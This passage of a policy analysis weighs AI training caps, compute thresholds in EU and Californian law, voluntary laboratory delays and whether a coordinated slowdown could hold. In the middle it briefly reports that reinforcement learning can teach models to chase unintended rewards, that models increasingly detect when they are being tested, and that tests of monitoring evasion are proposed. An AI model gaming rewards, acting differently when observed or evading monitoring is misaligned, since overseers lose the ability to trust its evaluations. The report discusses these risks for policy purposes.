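|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its public index, where the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

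Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure once a limit depends on it. A developer could leave most code out of pre-training and teach it later, which would make the model look weak on a test made of code. Pachocki makes a similar concession when he says that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. Microsoft's AI chief also objects that laboratories use different test data, so their scores aren't comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

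Kaplan's third objection is that a cap would push laboratories toward smaller pre-trained models with more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger models behaved somewhat better, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes such scores harder to interpret.

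His examples from OpenAI date from 2024 and early 2025, when the loss of the company's models was hardly changing. It fell quickly in 2026, which Pachocki links to the breakthroughs in mathematics. Both stages of training can evidently produce large gains, so a cap on pre-training would prevent only some of them. Kaplan would combine a capability score with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the laboratories would verify the results.

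### Whether spending would fall or move

Under a cap on pre-training, the largest run could still become more expensive through post-training. Suppose a $500 million run now splits its cost evenly between the two stages. If the pre-training budget stayed the same, a $5 billion run would spend 19 times as much on post-training. The cap would give developers a reason to try to expand reinforcement learning that much, though they might not find enough good problems for it.

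*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) repeats Anthropic's concern that laboratories could also spend the waiting time looking for better training methods, though that research needs chips too. If spending kept growing and chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates during a year at the limit, a laboratory's next pre-training run could have about 16 times the effective compute of its last one. The cap would then have delayed a large run and made the eventual jump bigger.

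A cheaper final run would not save a laboratory much either. McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were ahead of everyone else's, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. At $2 per chip-hour and 30% of peak speed, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $185 million. That is about 3% of the $5.9 billion Anthropic spent on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of the year. The company would also still have to pay most of its purchase commitments.

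A cap would reduce total spending only if it made investors expect less from AI. Wachter and Wachter calculated that the cloud companies' investment would fall to a little over half its 2026 level if AI's productivity did not jump again. A limit could have that effect if it held back the capabilities gained from every stage of training, but probably not if laboratories could get around it with reinforcement learning.

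### Legal thresholds

Some laws already apply to AI models based on how much compute was used to train them. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. *AI #148* (thezvi) describes New York's RAISE Act as the state's own version of SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California applies its law to matter well beyond the state.

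At the same rental price, a run at the European threshold would cost about $19 million and one at the Californian threshold about $185 million. Neither law forbids larger runs or adds duties as runs grow, so a $5 billion run carries much the same obligations as a $200 million one. Compliance is a small part of either budget, and a smaller share of the larger one.

Penalties could matter more, at least in Europe. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue. At Anthropic's November revenue pace, that would be about $2.4 billion, or roughly the cost of using a gigawatt data centre for 100 days. The EU can also order a model off the market. But the rules don't limit how much a developer can spend if it complies with them.

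Both laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, which avoids one of the gaps in a perplexity cap. But unlike such a cap, they let a developer use better algorithms to train a stronger model without crossing the threshold. McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had already fallen outside California's rules because of its threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. That would bring more models under the law without restricting how much a company spends on them.

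### Delays that laboratories chose

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a finished model can't recover the money spent on training it, and OpenAI kept ordering capacity in November. The delay may have left OpenAI with less money to invest later, since the missing model could be one reason its revenue stalled that autumn. There is no direct evidence that it was.

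OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Some of that work later resumed under stronger controls while the rest stayed paused, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. Pausing training affects spending on runs more directly than delaying a release does, but a laboratory still pays the same for rented chips during the pause and can use them to serve customers or for other research.

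Anthropic has postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continue and that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and related work. If spending on the largest run grows 3.5× a year, a six-week delay leaves it 13% lower on any given date than it would otherwise have been, but does not change how high spending can eventually go.

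Outsiders can't easily check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the article accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but they clearly didn't treat it as a serious loss.

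Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and it wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. If each generation of models takes a year to develop and depends on help from the previous one, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 25%, and a 14-day wait by about 4%.

### Whether an agreement could hold

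Each laboratory gains if its rivals slow down and it doesn't. Anthropic's customers pay mostly for its newest models, so a company that held back alone for half a year could lose many customers. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they didn't know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. According to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published by thezvi, the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped earlier commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risks.

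An agreement might still work because few companies would have to join. Five American laboratories used about 38% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and the gigawatt sites that could handle a $5 billion run are visible from space. It would be easier for inspectors to count chips and check how their owners use them than to judge a model's intelligence.

That reply is much stronger for the largest runs than for the best models. If $185 million is enough to train a frontier model, hundreds of companies could afford the final run, but they lack the research that makes such a cheap run possible, on which Anthropic spends billions. Research methods spread, though, and training gets cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given standard falls 4.5× a year, a model that costs $5 billion to train today could be matched for about $56 million in three years. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and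 Sutskever wrote that because costs were falling and the number of developers was growing, stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and even that might fail. In September 2026 OpenAI predicted that openly available models would increasingly approach the current frontier. An agreement among a few laboratories could therefore give safety researchers some extra years, but it would need more members the longer it lasted.

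Rivalry with China also limits how long American laboratories would be willing to wait. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Qian replies that nobody in Washington seems able to say how large a lead would be enough. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. Chinese laboratories would have less to copy if American ones slowed down, so part of the lead would survive. On those estimates, American laboratories could delay for six weeks and stay ahead, but a cap that lasted several years would probably need China's agreement too.
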